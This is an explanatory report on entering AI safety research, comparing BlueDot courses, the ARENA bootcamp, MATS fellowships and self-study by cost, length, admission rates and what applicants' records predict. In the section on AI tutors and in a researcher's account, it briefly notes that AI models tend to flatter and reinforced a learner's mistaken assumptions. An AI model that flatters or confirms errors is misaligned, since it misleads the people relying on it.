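# Courses, bootcamps and fellowships versus self-study for entering AI safety research

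## What are the routes, what do they cost and how hard are they to get into?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals that nobody intended. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains newcomers, estimates that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. Newcomers usually arrive by some mix of four routes. They can take a short online discussion course, such as those BlueDot runs; attend ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a five-week coding bootcamp in London; win a place at MATS, a mentored research fellowship of about 12 weeks; or teach themselves from free materials.

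Many people take several of these routes in turn. BlueDot lists ARENA and MATS among the possible next steps after its technical course, and MATS recommends ARENA to people who want to strengthen an application. People studying alone often work through ARENA's free online exercises.

### BlueDot: a map of the field

BlueDot grew out of an attempt to improve a reading group in Cambridge, England. In late 2020 the group, which met to discuss a paper or blog post, was the city's only regular AI safety activity. According to EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, newcomers lacked the background to follow the discussions and tended not to come back. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to put together a curriculum that covered the subject in order. He and a fellow researcher, Evan Hubinger, tested it between January and March 2021 with ten people who led AI safety groups around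 the world. When EA Cambridge opened a second round that summer, the organiser expected about 50 applications and got more than 250. The 168 people admitted met in groups of about five for seven weekly discussions, and could then do a small project of their own.

That course became AGI Safety Fundamentals, or AGISF (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). In 2022 the team behind it founded BlueDot Impact to work only on courses. BlueDot switched to monthly courses in 2025 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, according to its *About us* page, and more than 10,000 people have now taken part in its courses.

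Most people start with AGI Strategy, a course on where AI is heading, what could go wrong and who is trying to address it. Each week, a participant spends about three hours reading and writing, then joins a two-hour video call with a facilitator and around eight others. The course takes five weeks, or five days for people who are free to study full-time, and both versions total 25 hours, according to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* page.

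BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course is the closest to research. It takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks, and covers the main technical approaches. These include mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output), evaluations of what models can and will do, and AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its operators). BlueDot Impact also offers *Frontier AI Governance*, which takes 40 hours, and lists a biosecurity course at 30 hours.

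These courses are meant to leave participants with a view on which problems matter and a next step to take. They don't make anyone a researcher, and BlueDot does not claim they do. Participants who want a piece of work to show can apply for a further 25-hour project with a weekly check-in, which ends in a published write-up, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* page.

### ARENA: engineering skill

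ARENA takes up the whole working week. Its eighth cohort met from 25 May to 26 June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared workspace for people in the field. According to ARENA, the timetable was:

- an optional week on the basics of neural networks, which two people skipped;
- a week on transformers, the design behind today's language models, and on interpretability;
- a week on reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding it;
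- a week on evaluating language models;
- a final week of projects and career planning.

ARENA participants code in pairs. At the end of each day they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to match partners who work well together. After the first week, at least two guest speakers came each week, mostly from AI companies and safety organisations.

ARENA aims to teach people to build models, take them apart and test them in code. It says it is not for true beginners. Of the 26 people who finished, twelve held or were pursuing doctorates and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety.

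### MATS: a supervised research project

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, has run since late 2021 and has 631 alumni. It is organised around mentors rather than a syllabus like ARENA's. Each mentor, or small group of mentors, leads a "stream", sets its research agenda and chooses its fellows. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* page compares applying to a stream with approaching PhD supervisors. The streams are grouped into seven broad tracks, ranging from empirical research on models to policy and biosecurity.

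According to MATS (2026), fellows spend the first few weeks settling on a project with their mentor and the rest carrying it out, with regular meetings. A research manager, separate from the mentor, helps when a project stalls and can advise on careers or publication. The two milestones are a written research plan and a poster presented at a symposium. Fellows share offices, meals and housing, mainly in Berkeley and London.

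After the first twelve weeks of MATS, fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and about three-quarters continue into it. For them, MATS lasts between nine and fifteen months in total, which is closer to a junior research job than to a course.

### Self-study: no admission, no timetable

Self-study here means learning from free materials and one's own projects, without admission to a program. It has no set length or place. BlueDot publishes its reading lists. It also lets groups of friends, colleagues or students run their own version of a course without asking permission (BlueDot Impact, 2026). Four friends who work through a BlueDot reading list and hold a weekly call are therefore doing something between a course and self-study. Self-study can lead to anything from a general grasp of the arguments to a published paper, depending on what the person sets out to do.

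### What each route costs the participant

BlueDot Impact's courses are free. The organisation considered charging in 2024 but decided against upfront fees, according to its *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Part-time participants spend five hours a week on a course, which fits around most jobs, so they need not lose any pay.

ARENA houses its participants. In 2026 they stayed at Canary Wharf, 40 minutes from the office, in rooms without air conditioning during several heatwaves. For anyone with a job, the bigger cost is probably lost pay. Someone on £60,000 a year who takes five weeks of unpaid leave gives up about £5,800 before tax.

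MATS pays its fellows, and the amount has risen quickly. In summer 2026 it offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, which is time on the specialised chips that run AI models. For summer 2027 it offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for compute, along with free housing and food, travel, and a US visa where needed. The winter 2027 stipend is also $19,200, paid as $6,400 a month for three months, but technical streams can get up to $16,000 a month for compute. MATS pays $7,680 a month during the extension.

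The compute budget is for experiments, so only the stipend should be compared with a salary. At $6,400 a month, it would come to $76,800 over a full year, and housing and food are also provided during the fellowship. This is usually a raise for a doctoral student but a large pay cut for a senior software engineer in San Francisco.

Self-study materials are free, but studying full-time can mean giving up a lot of income. ARENA's participants guessed that learning its content on their own would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, which is about $14,000 of unpaid time at the MATS stipend rate. People who study in the evenings keep their wages but will take much longer.

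Grants can cover some of this. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* page lists two that suit people teaching themselves, and neither requires a BlueDot course:

- Rapid Grants of up to $20,000. BlueDot has made 1,359 of them, worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each on average.
- Career Transition Grants of $20,000 to $200,000. BlueDot has made 84, worth $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each.

BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* page lists the conditions for the larger grant. Recipients must work on the transition full time, send weekly updates and return any unspent money when they find a full-time role. BlueDot wants evidence that applicants are already moving into the field, so the grant is not meant for people taking a first look at the subject. It generally won't pay for a master's degree or PhD. BlueDot also cannot send money to India, China and 21 other countries and territories, which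 excludes many people for whom a grant would go furthest. Rapid Grants can now pay for a person's time and living costs.

MATS points applicants to several other funders that support independent research or skill-building, including Manifund and Coefficient Giving. When it was called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving described funding for independent study and career changes in *Career development and transition funding*.

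### What each route costs the funder

BlueDot Impact later reported that its 2022 alignment course cost roughly £440 per student to run. If that covers all 342 people who received offers, the whole course cost about £150,000. Much of the expense was labour. Two staff members spent two weeks reading applications, and a third spent three months on logistics. BlueDot has since automated most of that work, but it now also employs people to lead discussions, so the current cost could be higher or lower. The $71 million BlueDot has raised in total doesn't show the cost per student, because it also pays for grants and in-person programs.

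The summer 2027 stipend and compute budget for one MATS fellow come to $43,200, dozens of times what BlueDot spent on a student in 2022. MATS also pays for housing, food, travel, offices and staff. For that money, a funder gets three months of a researcher's work rather than a few weeks of guided reading.

### How hard it is to get in

Getting into BlueDot used to be fairly easy. The summer 2021 round accepted 168 of 258 applicants, or 65% (EA Cambridge also gives a figure of 268 applications, which would make it 63%). In 2022 BlueDot made 342 offers from 450 applications, or 76%.

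In April 2026, BlueDot Impact was rejecting more than half of the applications to its introductory course, according to its *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, though it does not give the exact rate. The technical course has stricter entry requirements. Rejected applicants had often misunderstood what the course was for, knew too little about how language models are trained, or gave little sign that they would act on what they learned, according to BlueDot's *Avoid technical AI safety application mistakes*.

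ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth cohort. Its report is inconsistent about how many were accepted, giving 30 offers in one place (5.3% of applications) and 35 people selected in another (6.1%). The second figure fits the rest of the report better, because eight of the 35 could not attend and 27 people started. Applicants had to pass a coding test and an interview.

MATS offered places to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants (5.5%) in summer 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the program's application records. MATS put about 63 more people on a waiting list, and admitting all of them would have raised the rate to about 8%. The program tells applicants to expect an acceptance rate of 4% to 7%.

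| Route | Length | Format | Cost to the participant | Admission rate | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | 25–40 hours, over one intensive week or several part-time weeks | Online reading and small-group discussion | Free; fits around a job | Below 50% of applications (AGI Strategy, April 2026) | Orientation and a next step |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | In-person coding in pairs, London | Housing provided; five weeks away from other work | 5–6% of applications (2026) | Engineering skill |
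| MATS | About 12 weeks, often followed by 6–12 months more | Research with a mentor, mainly in Berkeley or London | Pays $19,200 plus housing, food and travel (summer 2027); time away from other work | 5.5% of applicants (summer 2026) | A supervised research project |
| Self-study | Open-ended | Free materials and own projects | Materials free; unpaid time unless a grant covers it | No admission | Depends on the learner's plan |

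These percentages are a poor measure of each program's standards because they depend heavily on who applies. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course accepted 63% of applicants who had heard of it through LessWrong, a forum with a lot of AI safety discussion, and 14% of those who came from LinkedIn advertisements. A program that advertises more widely will look more selective, even if it takes the same people. The percentages are also affected by the number of places, which at BlueDot then depended on how many facilitators it could find.

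ARENA's rate has fallen for similar reasons. Its seventh cohort had 29 participants from about 370 applications (about 8%), and its eighth had 27 starters from 571 (just under 5%).

ARENA and MATS have near-identical acceptance rates, but MATS may be harder to get into because its applicants may well be the stronger group. Some have already been through ARENA or a course like BlueDot's, though nobody has published a comparison of the two pools. The rates also cover only one round, and people can apply again. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, does not count an earlier application against anyone, and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

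## What can be learned alone, and what does a program add?

Applicants who are waiting for a decision or have been turned down can start BlueDot's readings and ARENA's exercises straight away. ARENA published its exercises partly because it had far more applicants than places. It tells people studying alone to go at their own pace and does not expect them to keep up with the bootcamp.

Mechanistic interpretability has an unusually detailed self-study plan, written by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors fellows at MATS. He last revised the plan in September 2025 and added links to newer posts on research directions that December.

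### Nanda's plan

Nanda advises people to learn the bare minimum, start doing research, and pick up the rest as their projects require it. This advice is for people who already know basic Python and the main ideas of machine learning.

Nanda says the basics should take at most a month, or about 200 hours, which is 20 weeks for someone studying ten hours a week. Learners brush up on linear algebra (the maths of vectors and matrices), write a small language model from scratch and practise a handful of techniques for looking inside one. Most of the coding practice comes from ARENA's exercises, though Nanda tells learners to do only some of them. They should be able to explain each core technique correctly and code it on a small model, using documentation and AI as much as they need. Nanda suggests reading at least one paper closely and skimming the rest, and warns academics in particular against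 reading for months before writing any code.

The next stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days, with results that nobody else needs to see. Repeating a published result and extending it slightly is a good way to start. For example, a learner could take the single direction that researchers found in a model's internal activity, which controls whether the model refuses a request, and look for a similar one in a newer model. Nanda suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and spending at least an hour at the end of each project working out what went wrong.

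After that, learners move to sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint they decide whether to continue, and Nanda thinks they should usually drop the project unless it looks really promising. The projects they continue become longer ones, which they should write up and publish.

This order is based on how quickly people find out whether they did something well. They can see within minutes whether code works. It can take weeks to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing, and months to learn whether the original idea was any good. Nanda therefore has beginners practise running experiments first and borrow ideas from existing papers.

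### An exercise from the plan

One of Nanda's early exercises is to build a "happiness" steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The learner looks for a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to happiness, then uses it to change what the model writes:

1. Ask an AI model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
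2. Run all 64 through GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, and record the activations at a middle layer. Leave out the first token (word or piece of a word) of each prompt, because its activations are often abnormal.
3. Average the activations for the happy prompts, do the same for the sad ones, and subtract: *v* = mean(happy) − mean(sad). The result, *v*, is the steering vector.
4. Give the model some new prompts. While it writes, add a multiple of the vector to its activations at that layer, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*.
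5. Ask another AI model to score the replies for happiness, and compare them with replies written without the vector.

The learner has to try several values of the multiple, *α*, because a value that is too small has no visible effect and one that is too large usually turns the text to nonsense. A higher happiness score shows that the vector affects the tone of the text, but not that the learner has found the model's concept of happiness, because the vector might only make a few cheerful words more likely. Reading the replies and trying a random vector of the same size would help to distinguish these possibilities, and this kind of checking is much of what researchers do.

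The exercise needs little computing power and gives an answer quickly. Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone for these two reasons and because there is so much teaching material. Research that involves training large models is harder to practise this way because each attempt costs more and takes longer.

In an earlier guide, Nanda and Smith wrote that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". Nanda is enthusiastic about the field, though, and admits to being biased about it. The plan prepares people for independent research, but most industry labs expect much stronger engineering skills, which Nanda says take far longer to learn.

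### What a mentor adds to learning

Mentors help most with the skills that are slowest to learn alone. A beginner might spend two months on an idea that an experienced researcher would have doubted in the first conversation. Nanda calls this judgement "research taste" and thinks people learn it much faster with a mentor. One way to learn it from a mentor is to repeat their reasoning back in your own words and ask what you got wrong.

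Mentors also get people to abandon projects that aren't working. Nanda calls this one of the most valuable things they do for their MATS fellows, and was surprised, when they began supervising, by how much difference a weekly check-in made. A weekly check-in is not much contact, so someone outside a fellowship could plausibly get a good part of the benefit by talking occasionally with a willing researcher. But Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have poor research taste.

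### How long ARENA's material takes alone

ARENA asked the 26 people who finished its eighth cohort to rate their skills out of 10 before and after the bootcamp, and to estimate how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone. They estimated 9.6 weeks, compared with the four weeks the bootcamp took. The sixth cohort, in September 2025, estimated 10.8 weeks, and the seventh, in January 2026, estimated 9.4.

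| Topic (one taught week each) | Self-rated skill before and after, eighth cohort | Weeks needed alone, sixth cohort | Weeks needed alone, seventh cohort | Weeks needed alone, eighth cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 to 8.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 to 6.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
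| Evaluations | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | – | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

By these estimates, the bootcamp saves the most time on reinforcement learning and very little on evaluations. ARENA agrees about evaluations, noting that participants felt they could have learned much of that week's material on their own.

The estimate for interpretability has fallen by about a third since the sixth cohort. The estimate for reinforcement learning is back where it started, and the one for fundamentals fell and then rose. Better AI tutors should have cut all three, which makes them a less likely explanation for the fall in interpretability. Some of the eighth cohort got through only about half of the interpretability material, so they may have been estimating the time needed to learn less of it. Each cohort had fewer than 30 people, and ARENA doesn't report how widely their answers varied, so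 the fall could easily be chance.

If the estimates are roughly right, a disciplined person could finish the free exercises before ARENA's bootcamp starts. Applications for the eighth cohort opened on 24 February 2026, and teaching began about 13 weeks later, on 25 May. Someone who began the exercises on 24 February and studied full time would have finished in early May. An applicant who was rejected when ARENA announced its decisions on 15 April, and who started that day, would have finished around 21 June, two days after the end of the cohort's last taught week.

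All of this rests on participants' guesses. ARENA did not test their skills at the end, and they were estimating how long something they had not done would take. People's self-ratings also shift as they learn. Some of the sixth cohort said they discovered the gaps in their knowledge only during the course, which would make their "before" scores too high. In the eighth, most people thought their first ratings had been about right, but a significant minority thought they had been too low.

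The respondents are unusual too. They passed ARENA's selection process, so they probably learn this material faster than most. But they also chose to attend a bootcamp, which may mean they find it harder than others to study alone.

### Getting to the end without a bootcamp

People might not actually put in those 9.6 weeks on their own. One participant told ARENA that it hadn't taught the material much faster than they could have taught themselves, but had "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted that they would have learned even a tenth of it alone. In a reply to a former ARENA teaching assistant's post, *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, James Hindmarch, who leads the bootcamp, said that people generally struggle to work through the materials by themselves.

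Some of what a program adds is practical. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* (2025), written by a participant, reports that people at the bootcamp code in pairs for six or seven hours a day. They can keep this up because partners take turns and can ask a teaching assistant when both are stuck. Someone working alone will get stuck more often and for longer, and may not manage as many hours.

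The participant, who had not tried studying the course alone, suggests a test of self-study that takes fairly little effort. The learner does enough of the preparatory material to get started, then the day on image-recognition networks and the day on building a transformer, noting how long each takes. Anyone who gets through these can probably manage the rest.

Learners probably shouldn't do all of the material, though. The interpretability week alone contained nine days of material in 2025, and people at the bootcamp attempted only some of it. The participant recommends skipping an early exercise on ray tracing and the section on training across several chips. When stuck on something important, learners should look up only the part of the solution they need, then continue on their own.

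A commenter on the guide calculated that someone doing one day of material a week would need 20 weeks to finish, and objected that this was too long to put off starting a project. Nanda's one-month limit is meant to prevent the same delay. Some people prefer to go slowly. In *deco's quick takes*, deco describes getting more out of flashcards, videos and extra reading than out of rushing through the exercises. This approach probably helps people remember the material, but it also makes it easier to keep studying and never begin a project.

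What people need from ARENA also depends on what they already know. In reply to a question about one experienced applicant, Hindmarch (posting as JamesH) said that the applicant could teach themselves any interpretability they lacked, and that the bootcamp would be more useful to them for reinforcement learning, evaluations and a week-long project with advisers.

### AI models as tutors

People studying alone can now ask an AI model to explain an error message instead of waiting for a teaching assistant. Nanda thinks anyone who doesn't use models regularly is missing out, and recommends using them actively. Learners can explain a technique to the model and ask what they got wrong, or have it write coding exercises with blanks to fill in and tests to check the answers. Because models tend to flatter, Nanda suggests presenting the explanation as someone else's and asking for harsh criticism.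 Learners can also use a second model to check the first one's claims.

Nanda advises people working through ARENA to use AI only as a tutor, in a browser, and not to paste in code it writes. Once they are doing research, Nanda thinks AI coding tools should be central to their work, but recommends rewriting the key experiments by hand before publishing if AI wrote most of the code.

There is little evidence on how much AI tutors speed up learning. Nanda noticed a large improvement in MATS fellows over six months and attributed a good part of it to better models, but this was an impression of how well they did research, and they also had a mentor. Some newer courses build a tutor into the reading. In *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, a learner liked being able to ask questions without leaving the page, but that convenience is little evidence of how much they learned. Nanda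 expected the advice on AI tools to become outdated quickly, and newer models have already replaced the ones it recommends.

AI tutors also don't solve the problem ARENA's participants mentioned most clearly, which was getting themselves to do the work. A tutor of this kind will answer questions at any hour, but it won't follow up if a learner stops asking them.

### Does ARENA teach the right things?

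About ten of the 26 participants in ARENA's eighth cohort criticised the morning lectures, usually for being rushed, especially in reinforcement learning. A similar number praised them. Nine chose interpretability as their favourite week, more than any other, though several found its pace too intense. Only one chose evaluations, where participants often found the exercises less polished and had trouble telling whether they were on the right track.

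One participant asked whether ARENA should spend less time on interpretability as the industry's priorities change. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team gave up the ambition of fully reverse-engineering models and turned to safety problems where researchers can measure progress on today's systems. Nanda warns that newcomers often take up topics that the field has largely finished with, such as tiny models trained to do arithmetic. People studying alone are especially at risk of this because they may have nobody to tell them that a tutorial is out of date.

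According to the 2025 guide to solo study, ARENA's course had almost nothing on how to align an AI system and nothing on AI control. In 2026 ARENA added a chapter on alignment science, exercises on AI control and newer interpretability methods. It also moved its material to a new website, where it plans to add progress trackers for people working independently. The eighth cohort's most common requests included more on coding with AI agents.

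A more basic objection is that exercises prepare people poorly for research. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a former teaching assistant who is now a research manager at MATS, points out that ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with a right answer and tests to confirm it. Researchers have to decide what to test and whether the result means anything. The post proposes replacing the taught weeks with four one-week research projects, after an optional week on practical skills such as setting up computing and coding with AI. Applicants would need to know ARENA's existing material already.

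An ARENA graduate who went on to MATS agreed and said that solving the exercises had not noticeably improved their research. They thought most of the really valuable material would fit into a week and that AI agents can now handle many of the details the exercises drill. The most valuable things they got from ARENA were confidence, friends and contact with researchers.

Hindmarch accepted that research projects would probably work better for people who already knew the material, but doubted that many applicants would get that far alone. He also noted that plenty of programs offer research experience and relatively few teach skills. Both sides therefore rely on a claim about whether most people can learn the exercises by themselves. A bootcamp should spend its time on research if they can, but dropping the exercises would shut out many of the people ARENA is for if they can't.

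ARENA's surveys give some support to each side. Participants in the eighth cohort, when asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, mentioned technical skills 18 times, personal connections 12 times and confidence five times. In the sixth cohort, connections and confidence both ranked above skills.

### From a BlueDot course to research

In BlueDot's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) judged that participants picked up knowledge of the field very well but that BlueDot was doing an "okay, but not excellent" job on skills. Most participants' ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones went from "poor" to "okay". Participants valued the group discussions for helping them understand the readings, meet people and keep up with the work.

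Even with that accountability, only two-thirds of participants attended the eighth session, and half submitted a project, up from 36% in the previous round. BlueDot rated 56% of the projects as high quality, so about 28% of participants produced a good one. Jones thought the improvement might have come from keeping groups together and adding templates, weekly goals and more feedback between participants.

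BlueDot has since split the project off from the course. It also kept AI control, which Jones was considering dropping in 2024.

In 2026 an independent researcher who had just had a paper accepted at a security workshop argued that many people who take AI safety courses never go on to do research. Of about a dozen of the researcher's friends who had taken a BlueDot course, very few went on to publish peer-reviewed technical work on AI safety. Those who gave up on research blamed a lack of mentorship and guidance.

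A dozen friends are not a representative sample, and a short course could hardly be enough by itself, since the researcher's own paper took eight months, half of that spent writing. Still, this fits Jones's assessment that participants learned about the field faster than they learned to do research in it.

The researcher's main advice is not to work alone. They lost a lot of time when AI models reinforced their mistaken assumptions, and they estimate that explaining ideas to a committed collaborator provides about 80% of the correction a mentor would. The figure is a guess from one person's experience, but the advice is practical because the collaborator can be another beginner. Nanda also briefly recommends finding collaborators, and says they are much easier to find than mentors.

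Nanda and the researcher disagree more sharply about when to give up. Nanda wants beginners to drop most projects after a week or two. The researcher made little progress that way and only produced something worthwhile after committing to one problem and working through the failures. Nanda's rule suits people who cling to a bad first idea, but it could harm someone who already quits whenever the work gets difficult. People working alone have to judge for themselves which of these they are doing, while a mentor could tell them.

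## What gets an applicant into a research fellowship?

A fellowship is one of the main ways to get a mentor, and many people take a course or bootcamp partly to improve their chances of getting into one. It is hard to tell whether this works. The best data, from applications to MATS, show almost no link between success and how many kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had tried. Success was more clearly linked to research skills and to having a referee in the field.

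### What programs and mentors advise

The ideal applicant, according to MATS (2026), has research experience, generally at postgraduate level, and knows the field as well as someone who has finished a BlueDot technical or governance course. The course itself isn't required, so studying BlueDot's free reading lists could provide enough knowledge. MATS recommends strengthening an application by joining a research program, attending a bootcamp such as ARENA or ML4Good, or working on an independent project, and does not rank these options. It also encourages people to publish what they find.

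SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is a part-time, remote program that matches people with mentors. SPAR's *Advice for applying* suggests that technical applicants complete ARENA's curriculum and do independent research, starting with something like replicating a paper. It also suggests applying widely. In autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Some of that gap may be because keener people send more applications, but the choice of project clearly matters too, since the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular five.

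Nanda calls public research "your best credential" and thinks good work counts whether someone did it in a prestigious PhD program or alone. Blog posts are a fine way to start, and Nanda thinks people overestimate how good a result has to be to be worth turning into a paper.

Nanda also recommends mentoring programs. They consider most alternatives to MATS lower in quality, but often worth applying to if the mentor is good. Nanda is not neutral on this, because they mentor people mainly through MATS, as they told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

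Nanda values programs partly for the reference a fellow gets at the end. Referees often exaggerate, particularly in the US, so employers give little weight to references from people they don't know. A MATS mentor often knows the people who might hire a fellow. Someone working alone can produce equally good research and still have no referee whom employers know.

### How MATS chose its fellows in summer 2026

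Most of the detail about MATS's selection comes from *MATS fellow selection*, a 10 May 2026 analysis of its application records. The analysis is unsigned and is not on MATS's own website, but it appears to come from inside the organisation. One of its 31 parts, *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentions a labelling step handled by someone called Sanyu, and MATS's staff page lists a Sanyu who runs the application process. MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives the same cohort size as the analysis, about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

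That was the first cohort for which MATS reviewed applications centrally. Before then, each stream had reviewed its own. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the new process had three stages:

1. A language model screened 2,203 applications and passed 1,991 of them (90%).
2. Language models scored the remaining applicants' materials, and 804 people went on to the next stage.
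3. Those 804 applied to particular streams, which could set work tests or hold interviews. The streams ranked 189 people. MATS made offers to 126 and put the rest on the waiting list.

MATS's own description of its process does not mention grading by language models, so this detail rests on the analysis alone.

Three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experimental research on AI models. Their composite score in the second stage was:

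score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical score, software engineering 30% and maths 20%. The research score counted in full if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, but was multiplied by 0.85 if the match was looser and by 0.60 if it was distant. A physicist with an excellent but unrelated publication record could lose 40% of their research score, so a project in a relevant area may help them more than another physics paper.

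MATS bans applicants from using language models to write their applications unless a particular test allows it, and may disqualify those who break this rule. The analysis found signs that applications with more AI-written text did worse, even without a formal penalty.

### What predicted success with the streams

The analysis mainly counts an applicant as successful if at least one stream ranked them. It measures how well a piece of information predicts this using the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen successful applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* gives these results for the whole pool:

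| Information about the applicant | Applicants with data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of earlier AI safety activity | 2,203 | 0.525 |
| Years of involvement in AI safety | 1,235 | 0.597 |
| Agreement with a reference ordering of AI risks | 2,199 | 0.646 |

We can't tell from the first result whether courses help people get into MATS, because the count combines courses with research programs and other involvement. So someone with one serious research position scores lower than someone who has dabbled in three activities.

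A mistake in the application form also swapped two sets of follow-up questions, so people who ticked "structured course" were asked about research programs and vice versa. The answers about which courses people had taken are therefore unreliable for anyone who didn't tick both, and the analysis does not compare people who had done BlueDot or ARENA with those who hadn't. The mistake didn't affect the tick-boxes themselves, so MATS could still check whether people who had taken any course did better.

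The question about risks comes closest to testing what BlueDot teaches. Applicants put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored how closely their answer matched its own. Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth that agreed most with MATS, compared with 3.8% in the fifth that agreed least. A course could help people answer this question, but so could reading on their own or working with people in the field.

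*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 among empirical applicants. The selection process itself produced much of this figure, because applicants with low scores rarely reached a stream that could rank them. Among applicants who reached a stream, the AUC was 0.68.

In that part of the analysis, machine learning engineering, the part of the score closest to what ARENA teaches, did not help predict which of the remaining applicants the streams would rank once the other scores were taken into account, perhaps because the weakest engineers had already been eliminated. Interpretability streams favoured maths and relevant research, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills, so applicants should probably choose their streams before deciding what to study.

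### Referees and publications

At first sight, the analysis of references supports Nanda's advice. Streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of everyone else. They ranked 11.3% of applicants with a referee in academic AI research, and 7.1% of those without one.

These gaps exaggerate how much a referee helps, because the comparison group includes people who fell out of the process before they gave any references. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, having a referee from an AI safety organisation had an AUC of only 0.568. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that, in the previous cohort, mentors gave fellows with such a referee an average of 7.65 out of 10 and the others 7.31. Knowing about the referee did not improve the prediction once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores.

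Publications have somewhat better support. In *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records were the most consistent predictor of both mentors' later ratings and whether fellows went on to publish. However, each cohort provided data on only about 50 to 80 people, and someone who has already published will often publish again whatever program they attend.

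This evidence suggests that people who have finished an introductory course should do research before taking more courses. A SPAR project is an attractive option because it can lead to both a paper and someone who can provide a reference. The evidence doesn't distinguish between papers written alone and papers written in a university lab.

### Getting in through a research task

Nanda's stream has its own admissions process, which is the clearest way into MATS for someone who has studied alone. For the winter 2026 cohort, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)* asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send in a write-up. About 32 people then joined a five-week paid online phase, which ended with a two-week project in pairs. The eight or so with the best projects went on to the full fellowship.

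Nanda wanted "the most promising people, not those who look best on paper". In the summer 2025 cohort, five of his eight fellows had very little prior experience of interpretability. For summer 2026, DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) advertised a similar five-week phase, again for about 32 people. The phase can also lead to a place elsewhere, because another MATS mentor, Arthur Conmy, interviews people whom Nanda doesn't take.

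Nanda's process picks people whom the general one would reject. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* identifies 23 of Nanda's trainees in the general applicant pool for summer 2026. Fourteen of them failed the second stage, but streams still ranked eight of these, mostly through Nanda's separate process. Streams ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed that stage and had no special route forward.

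Nanda had already chosen to train those eight, so Nanda's preference for them isn't independent evidence of their ability and doesn't show that the composite score was wrong about them. Their cases do show that a strong piece of research can make up for an otherwise weak application, if a mentor is willing to look at it.

### Getting in and doing well are different things

In three earlier MATS cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the same scores did not predict how highly mentors rated participants, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. It recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

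Only people who got in have ratings, which weakens the case against the test. Someone who got in with a poor coding score probably had another strength, such as an excellent paper. Good and bad coders could therefore get similar ratings even if coding ability helps people do research. MATS still gives applicants for empirical research a three-to-five-hour coding assessment.

Other information from the application did not predict performance well either. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined test scores, education and, where available, reviewers' scores. Together they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. These figures are probably too high, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 people with complete data, and in groups that small, a handful of irrelevant measurements can seem to explain 10% or more of the variation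 by chance.

A rejection is therefore fairly weak evidence of how well an applicant would have done. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), yeedrag describes how differently programs judged their applications. They got full marks on MATS's coding test and received a work test from a mentor they hadn't applied to, but MATS didn't make them an offer. Astra, a fellowship at Constellation in Berkeley, reused the same coding score and references and accepted them. ERA, another paid fellowship, also accepted them. SPAR first rejected them by mistake, then gave them a place after two mentors asked what had happened.

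yeedrag spent about 60 hours on seven applications. That is around the length of two BlueDot courses, but much of the work carries over, since many fellowships ask similar questions.

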